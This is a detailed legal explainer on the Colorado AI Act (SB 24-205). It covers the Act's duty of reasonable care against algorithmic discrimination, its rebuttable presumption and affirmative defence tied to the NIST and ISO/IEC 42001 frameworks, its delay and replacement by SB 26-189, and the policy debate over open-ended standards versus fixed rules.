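# The Colorado AI Act: its duty of reasonable care and its safe harbours

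## What the Colorado AI Act covered, and how it was delayed and replaced

The Colorado AI Act, formally Senate Bill 24-205, is a state consumer protection law that Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024. It covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home, a school place or medical treatment. It required the companies that build such systems, and the organisations that use them, to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination arising from their use. When the bill passed, the consumer group Consumer Reports described it in *Colorado General Assembly passes artificial intelligence consumer protection bill* as the first US law to protect consumers from high-risk AI across a wide range of uses. The legislature then delayed its start, and a federal court order blocked its enforcement in April 2026. In May 2026 Polis signed a narrower disclosure law, Senate Bill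 26-189, which replaces the Act from 1 January 2027.

Hiring software shows the problem legislators had in mind. Suppose a company receives 500 applications for one post and buys a program that scores and ranks the CVs. A recruiter reads the top 30. The program was trained on records of people the company hired in the past, and it gives lower scores to CVs with gaps in employment. Nothing in it refers to sex, but women who took time out to raise children miss the top 30 more often than men do. Lawyers call it disparate impact when a practice that is neutral on its face produces a worse outcome for a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. A rejected applicant is unlikely to notice, since she may not know that software ranked her. The employer may not notice either, because another company built the program. Representative Javier Mabrey, quoted in KUNC's *Colorado’s fierce two-year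 fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law*, complained that "these black boxes are deciding who gets hired, who gets housing".

### The statutory definitions

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) calls the harm algorithmic discrimination and defines it as any condition in which the use of an AI system results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours a person or group on a protected ground. The grounds are age, colour, disability, ethnicity, genetic information, limited proficiency in English, national origin, race, religion, reproductive health, sex, veteran status, and any other classification that state or federal law protects. Because the definition includes "impact", it covers cases like the CV program, where nobody set out to treat women differently. The word "unlawful" ties the definition to discrimination law outside the Act,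 though the definition does not list the relevant statutes.

The definition excludes a company's use of a system solely to test it for discrimination, or solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. It also excludes the conduct of private clubs that are not open to the public.

The Act applied only where a consequential decision was at stake, meaning one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a Colorado resident receives something, or on its cost or terms, in one of eight fields:

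- education
- employment
- financial or lending services
- essential government services
- health care
- housing
- insurance
- legal services

The Act classed an AI system as high-risk if it made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in making one. The label therefore depended on how an organisation used the system, not on the model's size or sophistication. An old credit-scoring model could be high-risk while a far more capable chatbot was not.

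The Act's coverage depended heavily on the phrase "substantial factor". The factor had to assist in making the decision, be capable of altering its outcome, and come from an AI system. The Colorado General Assembly also included any AI-generated content, prediction or recommendation about a person that someone used as a basis for the decision. This threshold was low enough that the CV ranking would meet it even though a human recruiter makes the final choice. Nobody would need to show that the ranking changed the result for a particular applicant, only that it could have.

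A deployer is a person doing business in Colorado who uses a high-risk system, such as the employer in the example. A developer is a person doing business in Colorado who builds an AI system or "intentionally and substantially modifies" one, which means deliberately changing it in a way that creates a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. The software company in the example is a developer. The employer could become one too if, say, it retrained the program on its own personnel files and this created such a risk. Changes that a system makes by continuing to learn after its release do not count if the deployer planned for them in its initial impact assessment and the technical documentation records them.

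### Exclusions, insurers and banks

The Act exempted systems intended for a narrow procedural task, and systems that looked for patterns in past human decisions and were not meant to replace or influence those decisions without sufficient human review. It also exempted many everyday technologies, including spreadsheets, calculators, spell-checkers, databases, spam filters, video games and anti-fraud tools that did not use facial recognition. Chatbots that answered questions or made referrals were on this list if a usage policy forbade discriminatory or harmful content. Any technology on the list lost its exemption if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one, so a spreadsheet with an AI feature that scored loan applicants would have been covered.

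The Act also excluded systems approved by a federal agency, such as the Food and Drug Administration. It excluded systems acquired by the federal government too, except those that helped to make decisions about employment or housing. Health-care organisations covered by the federal privacy law HIPAA were exempt for AI recommendations that took effect only if a provider acted on them, as long as the recommendations were not considered high-risk.

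The Act treated insurers and banks differently. An insurer was "in full compliance" if it was subject to an existing Colorado statute on insurers' use of outside data, algorithms and predictive models. So was a developer whose system an insurer used, if that statute applied to the developer. A bank or credit union was in full compliance if a state or federal regulator examined it under published rules or guidance on high-risk AI that were at least substantially equivalent to the Act. Those rules or guidance also had to require it to audit its systems regularly for compliance with discrimination law and to mitigate any algorithmic discrimination. Anyone who relied on an exemption had to prove that it applied.

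### The two named frameworks

The Act named two published frameworks for managing AI risks, and a company's use of them affected its legal protection.

One is the AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF), published in January 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the US Department of Commerce. Organisations adopt it voluntarily. It divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies, responsibilities and culture, including making someone in the company answerable for the CV program. "Map" means working out what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. "Measure" means testing for those risks, for example by comparing the scores of men and women with similar experience. "Manage" means deciding which risks matter most and acting on them, which may include switching the system off. The framework does not set a limit for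 differences in scores, so each organisation has to set its own. Because the Act referred to the "latest version" of the framework, a revision by NIST would have changed the Act's reference point without a vote by the Colorado legislature.

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, assigned roles, risk assessments, internal audits and reviews by senior managers through which an organisation controls its use of AI. A company can pay an outside body to audit it against these requirements and certify it if it passes. NIST offers no certificate for its framework. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows only that the company has a working management system, and a company with a sound system can still use a CV-screening program that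 ranks women too low.

### Passage, delay and replacement

Senator Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the Colorado Senate, introduced the bill on 10 April 2024. According to TSS Colorado's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*, he had worked with James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, on identical bills that other states could copy. As the Colorado bill neared its final votes, Connecticut's governor announced that he would veto Maroney's bill. The Polis administration wanted Rodriguez to accept a task force instead, but he went ahead with the bill on his own.

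The Senate passed the bill 23–11 on 3 May 2024. The House amended it and passed it 41–22 on 8 May, and the Senate repassed the amended version 28–7 the same day (Colorado General Assembly, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Polis signed it on 17 May, "with reservations" about its effect on innovation. The act's duties were to start on 1 February 2026, but almost at once Polis, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser signed a joint letter promising to revise it.

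The first attempt to amend the act came late in the 2025 session, when Rodriguez introduced SB 25-318 on 28 April. The bill, *Concerning consumer protections in interactions with artificial intelligence systems* (Colorado General Assembly), would have removed the duty of reasonable care and redefined algorithmic discrimination as a violation of existing anti-discrimination law, listing six statutes by name. It would also have exempted developers who release their models' weights openly, and delayed the attorney general's enforcement powers until 1 January 2027. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, Weiser (2025) called the bill inadequate and recommended a delay if legislators could not fix it in time. Technology companies, consumer advocates and lawmakers failed to agree on the changes, according to KUNC's *Attempt to tweak Colorado’s first-in-the-nation artificial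 intelligence law is killed* (2025). On 5 May, a Senate committee voted 5–2 to postpone the bill indefinitely (Colorado General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections*, 2025).

That left the start date of February 2026 in place, and the legislature took up the Act again in a special session in August 2025, partly because of its cost. Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect* cites the state budget director's estimate that the Act would cost the state government between $2.5 million and $5 million a year, and Polis's figure of up to $6 million. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB25B-008* (2025) shows that a Senate committee rejected outright repeal by three votes to two on 21 August. On the same day, another committee advanced Rodriguez's alternative, SB 25B-004, by four votes to three.

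As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) would have replaced the whole 2024 Act with a "Colorado Artificial Intelligence Sunshine Act". Deployers would have had to give each affected person a list of up to twenty personal characteristics that most influenced the system's output. Developers and deployers would have been jointly and severally liable for violations of law that the system facilitated, so a claimant could have recovered the whole loss from either, but developers would have had a defence if their customers had misused the product. Negotiations over this version also failed. The enacted *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) keeps the original heading about transparency but, apart from small changes of wording, only replaces "February 1, 2026" with "June 30, 2026" throughout the duties. The Senate passed it on 25 August and the House on 26 August, and Polis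 signed it on 28 August, according to Plural's *SB 25B-004* (2025).

Polis then convened a working group of technology, business, labour and legal representatives, which published a proposal on 17 March 2026. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) describes the proposal as a much narrower law, closer to California's privacy rules on automated decisions, that would give companies 90 days to correct violations and take effect on 1 January 2027.

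Before anyone had introduced a bill based on the proposal, the AI company xAI sued to stop the 2024 Act, and the US Department of Justice took part in the case. The company, the department and Weiser jointly asked the court to pause it. In their motion, which StateScoop quotes, Weiser promised not to enforce the Act, or any law replacing it, until he had finished making rules. The court issued an order on 27 April. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) describes it as a temporary restraining order that blocks enforcement during the litigation, while LawFuel describes a stay of enforcement that also covers the replacement law.

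After two years of deadlock, Rodriguez and his co-sponsors introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May 2026. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that the Senate passed the bill 34–1 on 7 May, the House passed it with changes 57–6 on 9 May, and the Senate accepted those changes 34–1 on 12 May. Polis signed it on 14 May. Rodriguez told reporters that everybody had both lost and won.

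### The status of the 2024 text after 30 June 2026

The statutes suggest that the 2024 Act did take effect, though law firms often write that it never did. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, for instance, says that Colorado scrapped the law before it could take effect on 30 June.

The official history gives 17 May 2024 as the Act's effective date. The Act was part of Colorado's code from that day, but its duties were to begin later, and the 2025 amendment set their start at 30 June 2026. Under section 5 of the replacement law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the new law and its repeal of the old text take effect on 1 January 2027 and apply to decisions made from then on. A few parts took effect on signature: instructions for the attorney general to write rules, a power for the insurance commissioner to do the same, a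 small appropriation and some technical provisions. None of them changes the 30 June date. Read literally, then, the old duties began on 30 June 2026 and bind companies until the end of December.

Legislators may well have intended something else. KUNC's report on the final vote describes the bill as another postponement, from June 2026 to January 2027, and it would be odd to impose an elaborate set of duties for six months after voting almost unanimously to abandon them. But the legislature knew how to write a postponement, having done so line by line the previous August, and SB 26-189 contains nothing similar. A court deciding the point would have to weigh the clear text against what the legislature probably meant to do.

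It is therefore more accurate to say that the 2024 Act was never enforced than that it never took effect. Only the attorney general could enforce it, and private individuals could not sue under it. Weiser had committed not to enforce it until his rule-making was over, and the order of 27 April blocked enforcement in any case. A company that ignored the Act in the second half of 2026 ran little practical risk, although SB 26-189 has no clause excusing violations in those months.

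## How the duty of care and the two safe harbours were written

The 2024 Act's central duty was set out in two sentences, one for developers and one for deployers. Section 6-1-1702 required developers to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, but only where those risks came from the system's "intended and contracted uses". Section 6-1-1703 gave deployers the same duty without that limit. The Act did not define reasonable care, a term from negligence law for the care a sensible person would take in the circumstances. A court would therefore have considered what the company knew or should have known and whether it had responded sensibly.

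The bill that the Colorado General Assembly first printed gave developers and deployers the same duty to guard against every known or reasonably foreseeable risk. The *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* rewrote the bill but kept this wording. Rodriguez then added the limit on developers' duty in the *Senate Floor Amendment*.

Suppose a software company sells a CV-ranking program for hiring, and a customer uses it to choose whom to lay off. If the company could have foreseen this, the original wording would have required it to take care against the resulting discrimination. Under the enacted wording, the company's duty covered only hiring, and the customer alone owed a duty over the layoffs. The phrase "intended and contracted" was also ambiguous. It could mean uses that are both intended and written into the contract, or uses that are either.

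Some later changes broadened the bill and others narrowed it. The floor amendment required developers to give customers a general statement of the system's intended uses. The final text instead required a statement of its reasonably foreseeable uses, so the software company might have had to mention layoffs in its documentation even though it owed no duty of care over them. The legislature also narrowed the definition of algorithmic discrimination. Until the bill left the Senate floor, the definition covered AI that "materially increases the risk" of unlawful treatment or impact. The enacted definition covered only uses of AI that resulted in such treatment or impact.

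### What developers had to disclose

Most of section 6-1-1702 concerned information. A developer had to tell the deployers and other developers it supplied about:

- the system's reasonably foreseeable uses, and any uses it knew to be harmful or inappropriate
- its purpose, intended benefits, outputs and limitations, including known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination
- the type of data used to train it, in summary, and how the developer had checked that data for suitability and bias
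- how the developer had tested it before release, and what it had done to reduce the risk of discrimination
- how people should use it, not use it and monitor it when it contributes to a consequential decision

The developer also had to give deployers whatever else they needed to meet their own obligations. To the extent feasible, this included material for their impact assessments, such as model cards, which are short documents describing a model's purpose, training and test results. A company that used its own system and did not supply it to any unaffiliated deployer did not have to produce the documentation.

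Developers had to publish a statement, on their website or in a public inventory, summarising the types of high-risk system they offered and how they managed the risk of discrimination. They had to update it within 90 days of substantially modifying a system. If a developer's own testing showed that a system in use had caused algorithmic discrimination, or probably had, the developer had 90 days to disclose the risks to the attorney general and to every deployer and developer it knew to have the system. The same deadline applied if it received a credible report from a deployer that the system had caused discrimination. None of these duties required a developer to reveal trade secrets, legally protected information or anything that would endanger its security.

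### What deployers had to do

A deployer needed a risk management policy and programme, setting out the principles, processes and staff it used to identify, document and reduce risks of discrimination. It had to keep the programme under regular review for as long as it used the system. It also had to complete an impact assessment for each system, at least once a year and within 90 days after a substantial modification became available. As far as the deployer reasonably knew, the assessment had to cover seven things:

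1. the system's purpose, intended uses, context and benefits
2. any known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, and what the deployer had done to reduce them
3. the categories of data the system processed and the outputs it produced
4. the categories of data, if any, that the deployer used to customise it
5. any metrics used to evaluate its performance and known limitations
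6. transparency measures, including any that told consumers the system was in use
7. monitoring and safeguards after deployment, including the deployer's process for oversight

The fifth item left the choice of metrics to the deployer, and nothing on the list expressly required comparing results between men and women or any other groups. A separate provision came closer to requiring this by making the deployer review each system at least once a year "to ensure" that it was not causing algorithmic discrimination. It is hard to see how a deployer could do this without comparing groups, but the Act did not specify a method.

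Deployers could use one assessment for several comparable systems, and could use an assessment completed for another law if it was reasonably similar in scope and effect. They had to keep their assessments and related records for at least three years after they last used the system.

The deployer also had duties to the people affected. Before the decision, it had to tell an applicant that it was using a high-risk system, what the system was for, how to contact the deployer and, if the state's privacy law gave her a right to opt out of profiling, that she had this right. If the decision went against her, the deployer had to give the principal reasons, including how far the system had contributed, what type of data it had processed and where the data came from. She could correct wrong personal data. She could also appeal, with human review if technically feasible, unless an appeal was against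 her interests, for instance because delay might endanger her life. The floor amendment would have made her show a material error or omission before a human had to review her case, but the enacted text dropped this requirement.

The deployer also had to publish a statement on its website describing its high-risk systems, how it managed their risks and what information it collected. If it discovered that a system had caused algorithmic discrimination, it had to notify the attorney general without unreasonable delay and within 90 days. The attorney general could also demand its risk policy, impact assessments and records. The Act exempted those documents from public records requests, but not the notice reporting discrimination.

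### Deployers with fewer than 50 employees

Rodriguez's floor amendment introduced an exemption for small deployers. In its final form it removed the risk management programme, the impact assessment, the annual review and the website statement. A deployer qualified only if it met all of these conditions for as long as it used the system:

- It had fewer than 50 full-time equivalent employees.
- It did not train the system on its own data.
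- It used the system for the intended uses that the developer had disclosed.
- The system continued learning from data other than the deployer's own.
- The deployer made available to consumers any comparable impact assessment that the developer had given it.

The drafting of two conditions was untidy. Read literally, the fourth condition excluded a system that had stopped learning, although such a system presents less risk of picking up new biases. The legislature presumably meant that any further learning must not draw on the deployer's data. The third condition cited the paragraph on developers' statements of intended uses, but that paragraph was later changed to refer to foreseeable uses instead.

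A small deployer that qualified still owed the duty of reasonable care. It also had to give applicants notice, reasons, a chance to correct data and an appeal, and to report discrimination to the attorney general. A ten-person firm could therefore break the law by carelessly using a discriminatory ranking tool, even though it did not have to assess the tool in writing.

### The rebuttable presumption

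A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion that a court must accept once one side shows certain facts, unless the other side disproves it. Here the conclusion was that the company had used reasonable care. A company earned the presumption if it had "complied with this section", meaning 6-1-1702 for a developer and 6-1-1703 for a deployer, and with any further requirements in the attorney general's rules. The floor amendment added the reference to rules. The attorney general could make these rules but did not have to, and Weiser had not finished them by April 2026. Contrary to a common belief, a company did not earn the presumption by following the NIST AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001.

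The frameworks had an indirect role for deployers. A deployer's risk management programme had to be reasonable considering a recognised framework, the deployer's size and complexity, the nature of its systems, and the sensitivity and volume of the data. Following the NIST framework would help an employer show that its programme was reasonable, which was one of the requirements for the presumption. The employer would still have had to meet the others, including the impact assessment and the notices to applicants. The developer's section did not mention a framework.

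The presumption of reasonable care gave companies limited protection. A company could use it only if it had met every listed requirement, and then only to answer a claim that it had nonetheless been careless. Each requirement was also binding in its own right, so an employer that forgot to notify applicants violated the Act as well as losing the presumption.

The presumption of reasonable care applied to companies that complied with "this section". The duty of reasonable care was itself part of the section, so, read literally, a company had to prove that it used reasonable care to benefit from a presumption that it had. A court would probably have avoided this reading, since it makes the presumption useless. The summary that the Colorado General Assembly printed with the original bill supports a narrower reading, in which the presumption depends on compliance with "specified provisions",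 and it lists the documents, notices and reports. Deployers also had to review their systems annually "to ensure" that they were not discriminating, so if a system was, the attorney general could argue that its deployer had not complied.

Even on the generous reading, the presumption helped companies only modestly, because the state would normally have to prove carelessness in a civil case anyway. A company with complete paperwork was presumed to have used reasonable care, and the attorney general needed further evidence to rebut this, such as an email showing that managers knew about a problem and ignored it. The Act did not specify how strong this evidence had to be.

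### The affirmative defence

The frameworks mattered more in section 6-1-1706, which contained an affirmative defence. The accused party must prove such a defence, but if it does, it is not liable even if a violation occurred. This defence covered any violation of the Act, including a missed notice or a late report, whereas the presumption concerned only reasonable care.

A company had to discover and cure the violation as a result of feedback it had encouraged from deployers or users, an internal review, or adversarial testing or red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. It also had to be "otherwise in compliance" with a recognised framework. A company that learned of a violation only from a newspaper or the attorney general's investigation would not have qualified.

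Legislators nearly removed the requirement to cure a violation. The original bill gave companies 60 days after discovering a violation to fix it, notify the authorities and provide evidence that they had mitigated any harm. The floor amendment deleted all of this, so a company could have escaped liability by finding a violation without fixing it. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Committee of Reference Amendment* then inserted "and cures" after "discovers", and the committee adopted it by ten votes to one, according to the Assembly. The Act left out the 60-day limit and the proof of mitigation, and it did not define a cure.

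The defence was harder to use than the rules on risk management programmes because it required compliance with the NIST framework *and* ISO/IEC 42001, or with an alternative. For the programme, the Act referred to the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 *or* another recognised framework. The original bill had named only NIST. The Senate committee's rewrite added ISO/IEC 42001 to both passages, using "or" for the programme and "and" for the defence, and later amendments kept the difference. It may have been deliberate, since a complete defence is worth more than help in judging a programme, but the amendments contain no explanation. A company that followed only the NIST framework could have tried to rely on the alternative, though this had to be "another" framework, which suggests one other than those already named.

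Both passages allowed the use of other national or international frameworks if they were at least substantially equivalent to the Act's own requirements. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Floor Amendment* (2024), moved by Representative Rutinel, added this condition to the passage on programmes, and the enacted defence contains it too. Because other frameworks were compared with the Act rather than with NIST or ISO/IEC 42001, they might have had to match the Act's provisions on notices and appeals, which the two named frameworks did not have to do. The attorney general could also designate frameworks.

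The company bore the burden of "demonstrating to the attorney general" that it met the conditions of the defence. The wording is odd because the attorney general would be the company's opponent in a lawsuit. Presumably the company would have tried to persuade his office first, and then the judge if that failed.

### Enforcement and penalties

The original bill let district attorneys enforce the law alongside the attorney general. For the first year, it also provided for a warning and 60 days to fix a violation if the prosecutor thought this appropriate. The floor amendment removed both provisions, so under the enacted text only the attorney general could sue, and he did not have to give a company time to fix a violation first.

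The 2024 Act barred private lawsuits, unlike the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, the older statute it formed part of. According to the Colorado Judicial Branch's notes on jury instructions, the older statute lets consumers sue for damages, and district attorneys can also enforce it.

The presumption and the defence applied only in actions that the attorney general brought under the 2024 Act. An applicant could still sue an employer under ordinary employment discrimination law, and neither protection would have helped the employer in that suit.

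A violation of the AI Act counted as a deceptive trade practice, with a civil penalty of up to $20,000, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026). Under the penalty statute, reproduced by FindLaw, there is a separate violation for each consumer or transaction involved, and the maximum rises to $50,000 if the victim is elderly. Before 2019, the maximums were $2,000 and $10,000, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protection Act*.

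### A worked example

Suppose an employer has 400 staff, too many for the small-deployer exemption. It receives applications from 200 men and 200 women, all Colorado residents, and its ranking tool advances 60 of the men (30%) and 36 of the women (18%). The women's rate is 0.6 times the men's. At the men's rate, another 24 women would have advanced. If the tool's choices had nothing to do with sex, directly or indirectly, a gap this wide would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

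The Act did not settle whether a ratio of 0.6 was acceptable, because it set no minimum ratio or maximum difference. The impact also had to be "unlawful", and employment law can allow a practice with unequal results if the job requires it. The employer therefore has to find out why women score lower. Suppose its annual review traces the gap to a penalty for career breaks, and career breaks turn out to be irrelevant to how well people do the job.

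The employer now has at most 90 days to notify the attorney general. The start date is less clear, because staff may calculate the ratio weeks before lawyers conclude that the impact is unlawful. A cautious employer would count from the earlier date. The Act did not oblige the employer to tell the software company, but if the employer does, its credible report starts the software company's own 90-day deadline for warning the attorney general and its other customers.

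To cure the violation, the employer stops using the tool, gets the software company to remove the penalty, ranks all 400 applicants again and reconsiders the women it wrongly rejected. The Act did not define a cure, so the employer could not be sure it had to reconsider past applicants, but correcting the software alone would not help them. If the correction creates a new foreseeable risk, for example by favouring younger applicants, it counts as a substantial modification and the employer has to complete a new impact assessment within 90 days.

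If the attorney general sues anyway, the employer can argue that it met the duty of care, which required sensible precautions rather than equal results. If it has met every requirement in its section, it can invoke the presumption. The attorney general might answer with evidence that a manager had seen the same gap a year earlier and kept the tool running. If the employer had failed to notify applicants, it could not invoke the presumption, and the missing notices would themselves be violations.

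The employer can also plead the affirmative defence. It found the problem through an internal review and cured it, so it meets the first condition. If it complies with both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with an equivalent framework, it should escape liability even if it was careless. If it follows only the NIST framework, it has to argue that one is enough even though the Act joins the two with "and".

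If both arguments failed, the maximum penalty would depend on how the court counted violations. It would be $480,000 if the court counted only the 24 additional women who would have advanced at the men's rate, and $4 million if it counted all 200 women who went through the discriminatory ranking. A failure to notify all 400 applicants could cost up to $8 million. The court could impose far less, since the statute sets only maximum amounts. The money would go to the state, so a rejected applicant who wanted compensation would still have to bring her own case under employment law.

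## Open-ended duty or fixed rules: the arguments and the evidence

The 2024 Act combined three kinds of regulation. Its duty of reasonable care was an open-ended standard, which left a court to judge afterwards whether a company had been careful enough. The notices, reports and 90-day deadlines were fixed rules, which a company could check it was meeting as it went along. The risk programme and impact assessments were management-based regulation, which required companies to find and manage their own risks but left the technical methods largely to them. People who argued about the Act often had different parts of it in mind.

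### Why a legislature might leave a duty open

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two forms by timing. A legislature decides what a rule requires before people act, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. Either way, someone has to work out how much care is appropriate. With a rule, the legislature does this once. With a standard, each company has to do it, mostly by paying for legal advice, and the court does it again if a case arises.

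A rule therefore makes more sense the more companies face the same situation. Suppose a rule costs R to write and r for each company to look up, while a standard costs each company s to interpret. For n companies, the rule is cheaper if R + nr < ns, or n > R/(s − r). To take invented figures, if writing the rule costs $1 million, looking it up $5,000 and interpreting the standard $30,000, the rule is cheaper once more than 40 companies need it.

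Far more than 40 employers rank CVs, so this reasoning favours a fixed rule for hiring software. But the Act covered eight fields, and a test designed for CVs would be of little use to a hospital deciding who gets a scan. Legislators would have had to write several rules and revise them as the technology changed, and they could have written bad ones. For example, a rule could require every group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's. It would forbid a tool whose results fell short because of real requirements of the job, yet permit one that rejected women for no good reason, as long as their selection rate was 81% of the men's.

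Management-based regulation is a way round this difficulty. It requires companies to plan towards a public goal but lets them choose how to reach it. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, contrast it with laws that prescribe a technology or a level of performance. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that it suits AI because the systems and their uses vary too much for uniform rules, and because developers know more about them than regulators do. Their example of a fixed rule is a ban on using race as a variable. A model can still learn to discriminate by using postcodes, and the ban may stop its developer from detecting this.

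They propose that companies document each system's purpose and possible failures, then follow a cycle of planning, acting, checking and correcting, which they also see in NIST's framework. They accept fixed performance tests for narrow, well-defined tasks, such as braking a car. Ranking CVs for one kind of job is arguably more like braking a car than like the open-ended work of a chatbot, so their argument for flexibility is weaker for hiring software than for general-purpose models.

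### What the Act's supporters and critics said

The sponsors argued that the Act would reward good practice. Manny for Colorado's *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (2024), a press release on Representative Manny Rutinel's website, quotes his co-sponsor Brianna Titone saying that the law "encourages developers to prioritize ethical considerations in their work". Titone expected this to make systems fairer and to reduce the damage that badly made ones do to the whole industry. Rodriguez called the requirements "baselines". TSS Colorado reports that he stressed in the Senate that the attorney general could take further advice while writing the detailed rules.

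Polis attached a letter to the signed bill objecting to what he called a "complex compliance regime". He singled out developers' reports to deployers and the attorney general, deployers' notices to consumers, and the appeals process. He also feared that differing state laws would deter competition. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) quotes his request that industry leaders and others use the time before the law took effect to "fine tune the provisions".

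Weiser's position was less clear. His office had testified that the bill contained too few guardrails, according to TSS Colorado, and he praised the Act in the sponsors' press release of 4 June. Nine days later he and Rodriguez joined Polis in a public letter that set out changes they would pursue. They wanted to limit the law to the most high-risk systems and focus it on developers instead of small companies that use other people's software. They also wanted to replace advance disclosure with investigations by the attorney general after the fact. Finally, they wanted to make clear that a consumer's right of appeal meant a right to complain to the attorney general, so a rejected job applicant would have had no right to make the employer reconsider her.

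The letter would have removed many of the fixed rules and left companies with the open-ended duty. That would have reduced their paperwork but made it less clear to them what reasonable care involved.

Business groups complained about both the paperwork and the vagueness. Sixteen organisations, including the technology trade group TechNet and the Colorado Hospital Association, wrote to Polis on 24 May 2024. Their letter, *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024), calls the Act an "untested regulatory framework" and objects that the bill passed in less than four weeks. Colorado businesses often had to read Connecticut's amendments to learn what would appear in their own bill a week or two later. The groups added that the attorney general's rulemaking power "creates even more uncertainty for businesses". But rules were also the obvious way to clarify the duty, so this complaint is persuasive only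 if they were likely to arrive late or add new requirements. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that the Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, told Polis the industry had had "very little opportunity" to test the bill.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Polis for a veto. It argued that nobody had checked for gaps in existing law before writing a new one, and that compliance costs could stop small firms from using AI to compete with larger ones. Its evidence on small firms was research that its own Technology Engagement Center had published in September 2023, before the bill existed. The largest figure in the Chamber's letter is a forecast by the consultancy PwC that AI will add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, which does not help to estimate the Act's cost. Neither the Chamber nor the sixteen organisations estimated what compliance would cost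 a company. The estimates of up to $6 million a year that circulated in the 2025 special session came from state officials and concerned the state government's own costs.

Consumer and labour groups welcomed the Act as a minimum. In the sponsors' press release, Kjersten Forseth, a consultant for the union federation Colorado AFL-CIO, said it would help ensure that "employees are treated more fairly". Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, praised its "basic information and safeguards". The privacy group EPIC later regretted that the replacement law dropped the duty of care, risk programmes and impact assessments. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) also notes that individuals cannot sue under the replacement law. They could not sue under the 2024 Act either.

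Coglianese and Crum warn that without continuing oversight, companies may "go through the motions", producing plans and analyses purely for form's sake instead of treating people fairly. They therefore want regulators or outside auditors to examine what companies do, but the 2024 Act did not require an outside audit.

### Whether a company could know that it complied

A company could know that it had sent a notice or updated an assessment on time, but it could be far less sure that its risk programme was reasonable. The NIST framework has no pass mark, so an employer that followed it closely might still have had to defend, years later, how large a gap between men and women it had chosen to tolerate. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not have settled the matter either, since it does not cover the software's results. Two decades earlier, Coglianese and Lazer had noted the "ambiguity over what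 constitutes 'good management'" in this kind of regulation.

The sixteen business organisations had a point about uncertainty, but the existing employment and discrimination law they wanted Colorado to rely on has no clear line either. Its nearest equivalent is the four-fifths rule, under which federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. As Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits*, the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission itself calls this "merely a rule of thumb". An employer can lose a discrimination case with a ratio of 0.85 or win one with a ratio of 0.6.

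The attorney general's unfinished rules might have reduced the uncertainty by, for example, naming a ratio below which a deployer had to investigate.

### Whether required planning changes results

The best evidence on required planning concerns pollution. In the 1990s, 14 US states required factories to review their use of toxic chemicals and to set goals and procedures for reducing the risk. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without such laws. Plants under the laws cut their toxic releases more than other plants did. They were also more likely to change their production to create less pollution in the first place.

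Bennear compared changes over time, so the result does not simply reflect factories in the 14 states being cleaner to begin with. But those states may have taken other measures in the same years, and their effects are difficult to separate. The data came from the plants' own reports to a federal register, the Toxics Release Inventory, so a plant could have appeared cleaner by reporting fewer chemicals. Bennear also investigated this possibility.

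*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* also finds strong evidence that state pollution-prevention programmes can affect pollution, based on differences in when states adopted them. Coglianese and Crum cite a fall in foodborne illness after regulators required food companies to plan for contamination. But Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, judge that the benefits are unlikely to be large or reliable enough for society to depend mainly on this approach.

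It is unclear how far any of this applies to discrimination. A factory that wastes fewer chemicals may save money, so a plan can reveal changes that its managers want to make anyway. An employer has less to gain from discovering that its software disadvantages women, and the discovery may help someone sue it. Pollution is also easier to measure than discrimination. Bennear could add up pounds of chemicals from a national register. The Colorado Act neither created a register of outcomes nor expressly required companies to compare groups, so a researcher would have struggled to repeat Bennear's study even if the Act had run for a decade.

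### New York's narrower rule

New York City chose something closer to a fixed rule. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group by dividing its selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, but the law sets no minimum ratio. Employers that break the law face a penalty of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

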